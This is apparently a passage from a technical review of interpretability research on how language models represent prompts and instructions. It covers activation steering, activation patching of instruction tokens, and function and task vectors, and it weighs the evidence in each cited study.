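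The difference between the models may come partly from how they phrase their answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answers in one word, so the inserted state leads directly to the number. Qwen3-VL-8B writes "There are four people in this image". By the time it reaches "four", it is processing new tokens through all its layers, with the image still available. The affine map may only have needed to change the first word from "Yes" to "There", and the model could then have counted the people from the image. The Qwen3-VL-8B examples are therefore weaker evidence that the inserted state contained the count.

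### Prompting and activation steering

Changing hidden states to control a model's behaviour is called activation steering. The most common method adds the difference between the mean states of two sets of examples, such as polite and impolite texts. Translation also adds a difference between means, but both sets contain the same stimuli, under two different prompts. However, steering methods usually change many tokens and let the user adjust the strength of the change.

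*One Vector or Many?* (2026) gives a condition under which a translation is enough. If both sets of states follow Gaussian distributions with equal covariances, adding the difference of means is the optimal-transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total squared movement. If the covariances differ, the optimal map is affine. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives both maps and finds that matching covariances as well as means works better than adding a vector. *SAKE* (2025) edits a model's knowledge by using a map of this kind to replace the final token's state in the last layer.

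These methods match distributions, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps match each stimulus's state under one prompt to its state under the other. Suppose prompt B swaps the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in place. The two distributions are identical, so the optimal-transport map leaves every state where it is. A map fitted to the pairs is the reflection that swaps the first two states.

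Steering by rotation also differs from the rigid tier. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes only the part of a state that lies in a chosen plane. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the method sets that part to the same angle for every input. With a target of 90 degrees, states at 20 and 70 degrees both end up at 90. A rigid rotation by 30 degrees would move them to 50 and 100, preserving the difference between them. The same paper, which proposes a competing method, finds that a fixed angle works for refusal but not for sycophancy.

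The tier maps predict only where the prompt-B states lie and don't test the path between the two prompts, so the small gain from the nonlinear tier doesn't mean that hidden states lie along straight lines. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves states gradually from one day of the week to another. The predicted day passes from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday along a curve fitted to the states, but along a straight line it jumps between days that aren't adjacent.

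### How one token can replace a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show how changing an existing token can reproduce the effect of adding a token to the prompt. For example, if an attention head gives an existing token a raw weight of 1 and would give the added token a raw weight of 3, the existing token can replace both if its weight is raised to 4 and its content becomes one quarter its original content and three quarters the added token's. The head's output is then the same as it would be with the added token.

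A single vector can achieve this match if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing what it contributes. The match is exact for one head and one attending token when the other states are held fixed. It is also exact for other attending tokens whose states meet certain conditions. For the remaining tokens, the error grows at most linearly with the distance between their states and the set of states that meet those conditions. Matching becomes harder as the prompt gets longer.

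Zhu and Zhu then applied existing steering methods over a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response and interfered less with general abilities. Steering one token can therefore influence a long answer, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte's choice of a single position is less restrictive than it may seem.

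Using a single layer may be a greater limitation. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate personality prompts and compared the results at equal coherence. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the prompt itself scored 91.5 for trait strength.

| Added vector | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength at every token | 57.4 | 95.8 |
| Strength depends on the token | 66.8 | 92.5 |

Intervening at all layers instead of one helped much more than adapting the strength to each token. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's single-layer results may therefore underestimate what a separate translation at each layer could achieve.

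### Reliability and uniqueness

A steering vector that works on average can fail on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), between 29% and 43% of samples shifted in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to derive the vector. On the least steerable datasets, about half did.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. This agreement is closely related to the translation share. Let $d_i$ be the change in stimulus $i$'s state and $\bar d$ the average change over $N$ stimuli. On the data used for fitting, translation explains

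$$\frac{N\lVert \bar d\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

of the change. If all the $d_i$ have the same length, this equals the square of their average cosine similarity with $\bar d$. An average cosine of 0.8 thus gives a share of 64%, and 0.5 gives 25%. A low translation share is therefore a warning that one added vector may not work for every stimulus.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that if small movements in some direction don't affect the output, adding that direction to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. They tested this in two models by adding random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as formality. The additions had an average effect of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on the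 trait scores.

Their evidence for equivalent outputs is weaker than these averages suggest. In another test, the differences reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. The added directions also changed the models' predictions, and much of that change evidently did not show up in the trait scores. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the formality vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and the perpendicular direction moved them by another 40.9.

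If inserting an affine map makes a model answer as it does under prompt B, other maps might do so too, so the answers alone can't show that the prompt changes the states as that map does. Cheng and Kriegeskorte have additional evidence because they fit their maps to the prompt-B states, rather than to the answers, and test the predictions on new stimuli.

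## Swapping instruction tokens between runs

Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted states at the last input token, which receives the instruction's effect through other tokens. To find where the effect comes from, researchers can swap the hidden states of the instruction's own tokens between runs. If a swap changes the answer at layer 5 but not at layer 20, the instruction's effect on the answer passed from those tokens to the rest of the network between those layers.

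### Swapping one key word

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, ran this experiment on post-trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, each prompt lists two facts, "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron", and then names the field whose value the model should return. The answer is "mango" for "fruit" and "iron" for "metal". The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in the field name.

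The researchers use activation patching: they run the "fruit" prompt but give the key word, at one layer, its hidden state from the "metal" run. The flip rate at layer $\ell$ is the share of the $N$ prompts whose answer switches to that of the other run:

$$\mathrm{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_n^{\,\ell} = y_n^{\text{source}}\right].$$

Here $\hat y_n^{\,\ell}$ is the answer after the swap, $y_n^{\text{source}}$ is the answer for the run that supplied the state, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

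A swap before the first layer is the same as typing "metal", so the flip rate starts high if the model can do the task. A swap after the last layer can't change anything, because the model computes its answer from a different token. The flip rate therefore has to fall between those layers, and the experiment shows where and how steeply.

Pola and Balasubramanian locate the fall by fitting a two-level step to the flip rates. They try every boundary that leaves at least two layers on each side, average the flip rates on each side, and choose the boundary with the smallest total squared error. Suppose eight layers have flip rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. A boundary after the fourth layer gives averages of 0.95 and 0.15 and an error of 0.14, compared with 0.45 after the third layer and 0.30 after the fifth, so the fourth layer is the instruction onset. The method would also place an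 onset halfway along a curve that fell by the same amount at every layer, so the fitted layer means little unless the fall is steep.

The researchers also used two other tasks. In one, the model identifies which of two people wanted to go to a named place, and in the other, it gives the first or last letter of a word. In all three tasks and all three models, the flip rate was high up to the onset and then dropped towards zero. The onset depth varied by task and model. Pola and Balasubramanian mark the onsets on plots but give no layer numbers in the text.

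Pola and Balasubramanian also tested tasks with two steps. For example, a record gives a color, "indigo", and an animal, "camel", and the model has to take the value of the selected field and return its first letter. Swapping "color" for "animal" should change the answer from "i" to "c". The onset came at about the same layer as in the one-step tasks. They conclude that the model has formed its plan for the whole task by then. But the swapped word determines only the first step, and the first-letter rule is the same in both prompts. The result shows that adding a second step doesn't delay when the model reads the key word, but it doesn't show when the model reads the first-letter rule.

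As a control, the researchers swapped tokens from the list of facts, and the flip rate was zero at every layer. This result was inevitable because the facts come before the key word. Causal attention makes their hidden states identical in the two runs, so the swap changes nothing. Swapping the tokens after the key word would be more informative, because their hidden states can contain information about it.

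### What the onset marks

Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the layer where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The experiment supports the first half of this claim. Swapping the key word's state after the onset rarely changes the answer, which suggests that other tokens no longer use that state. But the experiment doesn't show when the model starts carrying out the instruction, which could be much earlier or later than the onset.

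Suppose the formatting words after "metal" copy the key word at layer 5, and the last token uses that copy to look up "iron" at layer 20. The flip rate would fall after layer 5, although the lookup happens 15 layers later. Alternatively, the key word's own token could look up "iron" at layer 3, since it comes after the facts and can attend to "metal: iron". If the last token then copies the answer from that token at layer 15, swaps would work until then, 12 layers after the lookup.

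To separate these cases, researchers could instead take the key word's state from a prompt that contains "metal: copper" and insert it into one that contains "metal: iron". If the model answers "iron", the state carried the instruction, but if it answers "copper", the state already carried the result.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, Pola and Balasubramanian also swapped the state of the prompt's final token. The swap had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it, which fits the idea that the information reaches the final token late. The flip rate peaked lower than in the key-word swaps, and they infer that the instruction's influence is weaker and more compressed at the final token.

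That inference is doubtful, because replacing the final token's state after the last layer would reproduce the other run's answer exactly, just as replacing the key word before the first layer does. If the experiment included both of these swaps, the two curves would reach the same maximum. The lower peak may only mean that some layers still ran after the last swap, or that the model computes its answer from another token, such as a chat marker.

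### The same transition for ordinary words

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a similar transition for swaps of words that aren't instructions, which suggests that the onset doesn't mark the start of instruction following. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 144 prompts such as "Four months from May is", which combine every month with every interval from one to twelve.

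One intervention changes the input month. To turn "May" into "August", the researchers add the difference between the two words' average states at a given layer, so the correct answer changes from September to December. Another intervention changes the last token's state by adding the difference between the average state for prompts where the model predicts December and the average state for prompts where it predicts September. In both cases, the researchers measure how much the new answer's score rises relative to the old one's.

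Changing the input month had an effect mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the last token had an effect mainly in the last third. Changing the interval word instead of the month also had an effect in the earlier phase. Haim and McNamee describe this as a transition from processing the context to forming the prediction.

The vectors for the last token are bound to contain the answer near the output, because they come from prompts grouped by predicted answer. It is more informative that the input words lose their influence at about the depth where the last token gains it. Pola and Balasubramanian's two curves show the same exchange, so the onset they report may reflect how a model uses any word in its prompt. They could check this by swapping "mango" for "pear" and comparing the layer where that swap stops working with the onset.

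*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* applies a similar idea, using masking instead of swaps. The researchers blocked attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards during translation and code generation tasks. They found a "task recognition" point after which the models no longer needed that attention. Masking tests whether later layers need the context at all, but like the key-word swaps, it can't show when the model begins to apply the task.

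Haim and McNamee also separated the direction of a hidden state from its length. At the last token, replacing only the direction in the late layers still changed the answer. Replacing only the length had no effect at any layer or token. This makes sense close to the output, because doubling the length of the final state doubles every word's score and leaves the words' ranking unchanged. At the input words, replacing the direction failed at every layer, even where adding a vector had worked. It may have failed because replacement erases everything else the word's state contained, which addition preserves.

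### Moving the end of an instruction into another run

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether a single token's hidden state can replace the whole instruction, not just a key word. In the supplying run, the model receives an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective. In the receiving run, a filler token takes the place of the instruction, so nothing in the prompt names the task. The researchers then replace the filler's hidden state with that of the instruction's last token, which is always a full stop or a colon. They call these transferred states instruction vectors.

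Some tasks share the same queries. For an adjective, the model must give either the antonym or the comparative. For an animal, it must either name the animal's typical color or say whether the animal can fly. Four more tasks come from the BigBench collection, including counting the objects in a sentence and identifying which of two statements is sarcastic.

The main measure is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer among all the words the model could produce. It is 1 if the answer has the highest score, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Bigoulaeva and colleagues prefer it to the answer's raw score because an unusually long vector can raise the scores of all words.

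The transferred states improved the answer's rank, mostly at particular layers or combinations of layers. Two layers together often produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, which the researchers call superadditivity. In the flying task, for example, layers 3 and 7 of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 were one of the best pairs, but each gave a much smaller gain alone. Statistical tests supported superadditivity for all models and tasks.

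The choice of measure can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the answer starts at rank 100, either patch alone lifts it to rank 20, and both together lift it to rank 2. Each patch alone raises the reciprocal rank by 0.04, and both together raise it by 0.49. This could happen even if the patches simply added their effects on the scores, because reciprocal rank changes much more near the top of the ranking. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found superadditivity in the raw scores too, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

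They infer that the instruction vectors of different layers interact nonlinearly. The interaction may have a simpler explanation. A patch replaces the filler token's entire residual stream, so the patch at layer 7 erases what remains of the layer 3 patch at that position. The layer 3 patch can then affect the output only through what the query's tokens read from the filler in the layers between. A patch at layer 7 alone cannot affect those layers. A patch at layer 3 alone passes through the remaining layers without the rest of the instruction, which the full stop would normally attend to. The pair may therefore work better because it gives the query's tokens a suitable instruction state to attend to in more layers.

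Experiments that patch one layer at a time can underestimate what a token contains, because a layer that seems irrelevant when patched alone may matter when patched together with another.

Superadditivity appeared in the base version of OLMo-2 and in both post-trained versions. Post-training mainly changed which layers worked best. For the antonym task in the 1-billion-parameter models, most of the best three-layer combinations included one of the last two layers in the post-trained versions, but the first two layers in the base version. The effective layers were also more spread out after post-training. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the post-trained versions gained more from the transferred states than the base version did, but the smaller models showed no clear trend.

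The full stop's state in the last two layers can therefore still contribute to the answer, whereas Pola and Balasubramanian's key words lose their influence well before the final layer. The models and tasks differ, but the two results would fit together if information passed from an instruction's key words to its end, and from there to later tokens.

### Tracing paths through a model

Transferring states shows that the end of the instruction matters, but not how the later layers use it. Most methods for finding the responsible components test them one at a time, which is misleading if the components work only in combination. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that doesn't intervene in the model.

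The method treats the network as linear for one particular input. In an MLP with the simplest kind of nonlinearity, each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. For a given input, the researchers record which units are on and write the MLP as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(m) = W_2\,D\,W_1\,m,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for the units that are on and 0 for the others. If one unit receives 3 and another receives −2, their entries in $D$ are 1 and 0. The researchers also hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values for this input. The model's final scores then become a sum over paths, each of which starts at one input token and passes through a series of attention heads, MLPs or direct connections to the output.

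There are too many paths to check them all, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow each head only to the token it attends to most. They keep a path if its contribution alone places the correct answer among roughly the hundred highest-scoring words. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this leaves at most about a thousand paths per token.

In most tasks, the last token of the instruction started more of these paths than any other token. Fewer paths are available towards the end of the prompt, so position alone wouldn't produce this. The exception was the flying task, where the full stop after the first sentence of the instruction started the most paths: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." This suggests that the model summarises an instruction as soon as it is complete enough to use, even if a formatting request follows.

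The researchers then counted how often each attention head lay on a path from the instruction's last token. They base their term "circuit selectors" on these counts. The antonym, comparative and color tasks share nearly all their active heads in the first two layers, but not in later layers. The researchers infer that early layers use shared components to build the instruction vector, which then selects the later components.

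The later part of this pattern is less certain because the set of active heads also depends on how the researchers trace the paths. They repeated the analysis, following each head to its two most attended tokens instead of one. They then compared the two sets of active heads by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table shows this similarity for the comparative task.

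| OLMo-2 1B version | Layers 0–1 | Layers 4–5 | Layers 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

In the later layers, changing a single setting considerably alters which heads are active for the same task. This instability may explain some of the differences between tasks.

The method also holds fixed what an instruction might change. If the instruction mainly switches on a unit that then processes the adjective, the traced path starts at the adjective and leaves out the instruction. A more direct test of circuit selection would insert the antonym instruction's vector into a run with the comparative instruction and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern.

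Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim that base models can build instruction vectors but need instruction tuning before those vectors can select circuits. Their evidence for this difference is weak, because they report the same pattern of shared early heads and diverging later heads in all three versions, and their main illustration appears to come from the base model.

### Early or just-in-time processing

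The instruction vectors suggest that a model summarises the instruction before it reaches the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this eager processing, in contrast to just-in-time processing, where the model works out the task only when it needs to answer. These terms refer to positions in the prompt, not to layers, so a summary at an early token can form in a late layer.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They prompted Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) with examples in the form "Q: … A: …", followed by a new query. They took the hidden state of one token at one layer and inserted it at the matching token of a prompt without examples. For most tasks, the state of the colon just before the answer restored much of the model's performance. The states of the other format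 tokens, such as "Q" and the colon after it, restored almost none of it.

However, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of those other tokens, even in a subset of tasks that shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a lasting signal that identifies the task from a usable representation that forms only when an answer is due. Their main results replicated in Qwen3 models, with a few more partial successes at other tokens.

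Differences between examples and instructions may explain part of the disagreement. An instruction is complete at its full stop, so the model has a natural place to summarise it, while each further example adds evidence about the task. However, the colon after the last "Q" also follows all the examples, and inserting its state at the matching position still restored almost nothing. When Li and colleagues inserted the same state at the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task. The state therefore held some usable information before the query, and which token received it affected whether the model could use that information.

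The order of the content explains less, because both studies put the instruction or examples before the query. Neither the full stop nor the colon after the last "Q" can therefore contain anything about the query. Order matters more in a comparison with Pola and Balasubramanian, who put the facts first. The model can already retrieve the answer at their key word, whereas a full stop before the query can only hold information about the task.

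The studies also look more opposed than they are because they score success differently. Bigoulaeva and colleagues count any rise in rank. If a transferred state moves the answer from hundredth to fifth place, the reciprocal rank rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Li and colleagues count only exact answers, so the same improvement scores zero. They also transfer one layer at a time, which would miss any effect that needs several layers. To settle the question, researchers would have to test instructions and examples on the same models and tasks, with the same transfers and scoring.

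Model family may also contribute, because the instruction vectors come from punctuation marks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on punctuation tokens at each layer and found stark differences between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. A full stop that summarises an instruction in OLMo-2 may have less effect in another family.

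A single token's state doesn't always hold a whole task. In two counting tasks, transferred states recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples. When the examples combined several tasks, such as an antonym followed by a translation, the state of the colon before the answer mainly supported the first task. Usable information about each later task appeared at the comma before its answer, but inserting the commas' states alone didn't restore the full ability. Li and colleagues conclude that models spread such tasks over several tokens and prepare each part shortly before they need it.

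### Transferring weights instead of hidden states

Swapping hidden states shows where information is during a run, but a layer that matters in such a test may only pass on what an earlier layer produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameter changes from post-training that produce instruction following. They gave a base model and its post-trained version the same input, copied the parameters of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the post-trained model into the base model, and measured how much this changed the base model's internal state.

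To measure the change, they find a direction that represents the instruction by averaging, at a chosen token, the difference between the post-trained model's states with and without the instruction. They select the layer where adding this vector to the base model best restores the instructed behavior, usually in the middle to late part of the network. At that layer, they compare how similar the two models' states are to this direction. A component's restoration score is the share of the gap between the models that copying the component closes, averaged over inputs.

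The researchers studied six formatting instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. For comparison, they also ran standard activation patching, which copies a component's output instead of its parameters. For the capital-letters instruction, copying outputs had the largest effects in attention heads in the middle layers, while copying parameters had the largest effects in neurons in the shallow layers. Few components ranked highly in both tests.

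In further experiments, disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. Disabling or restoring neurons after the chosen layer also had strong effects, which corresponded more directly to output words. Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons provide the information about the instruction, middle heads collect and direct it, and later neurons turn it into text.

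They also traced which neurons supply the middle-layer heads. Averaged over the 20 highest-ranked heads and the six instructions, 34% to 37% of these neurons were among those that weight patching had found directly. The individual neurons differed between instructions, and those found for one instruction usually restored that instruction best. The general sequence of neurons, heads and later neurons still recurred across instructions.

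The method may favor neurons over attention heads, and so understate what post-training changed in the heads. Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's parameters but only two of a head's four matrices, because several heads share the other two in some models. The six instructions are also the ones for which adding a single vector worked well. The benchmark's other instructions produced vectors too weak to analyse, and they may depend on neurons and heads in a different way.

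Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one, so the researchers usually estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient. The estimated top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the top 1,000 found by exact testing in the smaller model, but only 49% in the larger one, so results for particular neurons are less reliable at that size.

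### Probe peaks and patching peaks

Probes and patches can also point to different layers for the same information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* compares them on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John leaves. Models often choose Mary, the nearer name. A probe shows at which layer the right name is easiest to read from the hidden states. The patching test replaces the states of both names and the verb with those from another sentence of the same type. The lift in the table is how much more often this corrects a wrong answer when the model had answered the other sentence correctly than when it had not.

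| Model | Probe peak | Patching peak | Lift at patching peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | layer 7 | layer 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | layer 18 | layers 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B post-trained | layer 16 | layer 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B post-trained | layer 17 | layer 27 | 0.19 |

The peaks nearly coincide in the base models but are ten layers apart in the post-trained models. The researchers suggest that post-training moves the usable form of the information to later layers, leaving a stretch of layers where a probe can read the information but the model can't use it. In the small post-trained model, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states changed none of the tested answers at any strength, which supports the idea that the model doesn't use that direction.

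The evidence for a ten-layer shift is preliminary. The benchmark has only 48 sentences in three languages, and half of them are of this type. The patching tests started at each model's probe peak, so they could not have detected an earlier patching peak. Only the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen models form a matched pair of base and post-trained versions. For this type of sentence alone, the best probe in the small post-trained model is at layer 19, which reduces the gap to seven layers.

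The probes are also hard to interpret in the small models. Their accuracy fell sharply on verbs that were missing from the training data, so they had partly learned which verbs go with which answer. Their accuracy may peak at the layers where the verb is easiest to recognise. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe generalised well to new verbs across layers 12 to 25, and patching had nearly its full effect from layer 22 to layer 27. The two ranges overlap, but their peaks are ten layers apart.

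## Extracting task vectors from instructions and examples

A prompt can describe a task ("Map a country to its capital city") or give examples of it ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago"). Either prompt should lead the model to answer "Cairo" when the query is "Egypt". The swapping experiments gave conflicting results for instructions and examples, but they used different models and tasks. Extracting a vector from each version of the same task in the same model allows a fairer comparison.

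Two papers introduced such vectors in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* defines a task vector as the hidden state of a token near the end of a prompt with examples, such as the last arrow in a list of the form "Japan → Tokyo". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues, defines a function vector as the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads.

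### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues start with example prompts that the model answers correctly. They average each attention head's output at the last token over these prompts. The prompts ask about different countries, so the average mostly loses specific answers such as "Cairo" or "Paris" and keeps what the prompts have in common.

They then test which heads matter. They shuffle the answers in the examples, pairing Japan with Santiago and Chile with Tokyo, so that the prompt no longer shows the task properly. While the model processes this uninformative prompt, they replace the output of one head $h$ with its average $\bar a_h$ and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

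$$\mathrm{CIE}_h = p(\text{Cairo} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a_h := \bar a_h) - p(\text{Cairo} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect. The researchers average it over many tasks and select the heads with the highest averages, 20 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for country-to-capital is the sum of these heads' average outputs on country-to-capital prompts. To test the vector, they give the model a prompt that contains only the query and add the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network.

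Across six tasks, the vector raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples. Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead gave only 9.5% in GPT-J, so the selection of heads mattered a lot. The vector had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it only triggers the task and later layers must carry it out.

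A control experiment in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows that the vector's content matters as well as its size. In Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector for the pattern ABA raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, while accuracy with random vectors of the same length was 0.5%. When the researchers also disabled nine heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy with the function vector was only 13%.

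Function vectors and task vectors can give similar results. When Li and colleagues repeated their transfers with function vectors in Qwen3, the colon before the answer again worked best. In Gemma 3, however, they couldn't get function vectors to restore the task.

### Function vectors from instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions. Its vectors are sums of head outputs, unlike the instruction vectors of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, which are whole hidden states. The study covers 50 datasets and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: base and post-trained versions of four Llama models, and four training stages of OLMo-2 7B. A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

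An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They used three, all matched to the real instruction in length and in how probable the model finds the text:

| Baseline | Example for a country-to-capital instruction |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | a string of unrelated word fragments and code |
| Ordinary text from Wikipedia | "A major German defensive position" |
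| An instruction for another task | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

The choice of baseline could affect which heads the method finds. A head that only signals that there is a task could help after random tokens but should add little after another instruction. In practice, the method found similar heads with all three baselines, and Davidson and colleagues averaged over them.

The instruction-based vectors raised accuracy on queries without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The real instructions still did much better. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 7.7% with the query alone and 85.1% with the five best instructions. A single vector at one layer therefore reproduces only part of an instruction's effect.

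Vectors from examples reached higher accuracy than vectors from instructions, but they were tested differently, on prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers. If the task is to name capitals, such a prompt still shows that the answers are capital cities, even if they are the wrong ones. Each kind of vector did worse when given the other's test, and vectors from instructions lost more accuracy.

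### Shared and separate heads

The 20 heads selected for instructions and the 20 selected for examples have seven in common in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in common in the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples mostly engage different heads.

The overlap is small but far above chance. The 3-billion-parameter models have 672 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average. The 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets would share 0.4. The actual overlap is at least ten times as large in both cases.

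The cut-off at 20 heads may also exaggerate the difference. The top heads for examples have much larger effects than the top heads for instructions, because the effect of instructions is spread more evenly over many heads. When many heads have similar scores, small changes in the data can decide which ones rank in the top 20. But the top instruction heads stayed fairly stable across baselines and instruction lengths, so this effect probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

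Post-training shifts the instruction heads towards earlier layers. In the base models, heads selected only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than those selected only for examples, but in the post-trained models the two groups are at almost the same depth. The number of heads selected for both stays the same, and these tend to be in later layers. The shift contrasts with the later patching peaks in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, but those peaks concern the names and verb in a sentence, while Davidson and colleagues look for heads that provide the task.

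### Mixing heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, for example by taking the heads selected for instructions but averaging their outputs over prompts with examples. This combination usually lowered accuracy less than the reverse, except for the base models in the test with shuffled examples. They infer that instructions use heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the heads most important for examples are less useful for instructions.

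They support this with the heads' causal effects. The table gives the average effect of each set of 20 heads on the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Example prompts: example heads | Example prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
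| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than example heads have on instruction prompts, but the top heads generally have larger effects on example prompts. The asymmetry reverses when each effect is measured relative to that of the heads selected for that kind of prompt. Instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while example heads have 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. The causal effects therefore don't clearly support the asymmetry, and the accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence for it.

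A list of top heads can also hide heads that work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, but the same heads could support the right answer in another task. Davidson and colleagues average each head's effect over about 50 tasks, so a head that helps with naming capitals but hinders finding antonyms could be missing from their list.

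### From post-trained to base models

Task vectors extracted from instructions work much better in post-trained models. In OLMo-2 7B, their effect grew after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, but the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Vectors extracted from examples worked at every stage, including in the base model.

The researchers also added each post-trained model's instruction-based vector to its base version. Three of the base models became almost as accurate as their post-trained versions were with the same vector, while the Llama-3.2 models improved little or became slightly worse. So at least some base models can use a task vector even though they are worse at producing one. This adds to the doubts about Bigoulaeva and colleagues' claim that base models can't yet use their instruction vectors.

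A model can follow an instruction well even when the vector extracted from it is weak. With the five best instructions in the prompt, the OLMo-2 base model scored 82.4% and the final version 83.6%. Post-training therefore made the task easier to extract as one vector but did little to change how well the model performed it. The base model may spread the information over more heads, layers or tokens than the method captures.

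### The size and position of the vector

Adding both the instruction-based and example-based vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors carry different information. But adding two vectors also makes a larger change than adding one, and in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. Doubling was less effective when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, or when they tested an instruction-based vector in the example setting or the reverse. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from the different information, but the experiments don't show how much.

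The fixed layer causes another problem. In the main tests, the researchers add every vector after layer 9 of 28 or layer 11 of 32. The best layers in a full search were often different:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for examples | Best layer for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 14 |

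The base version of Llama-3.1-8B does worst with the fixed layer. It is the only main model where the combined vectors didn't help, and its instruction-based vector works best four layers higher. The overall pattern stays the same when each model is tested at its best layer.

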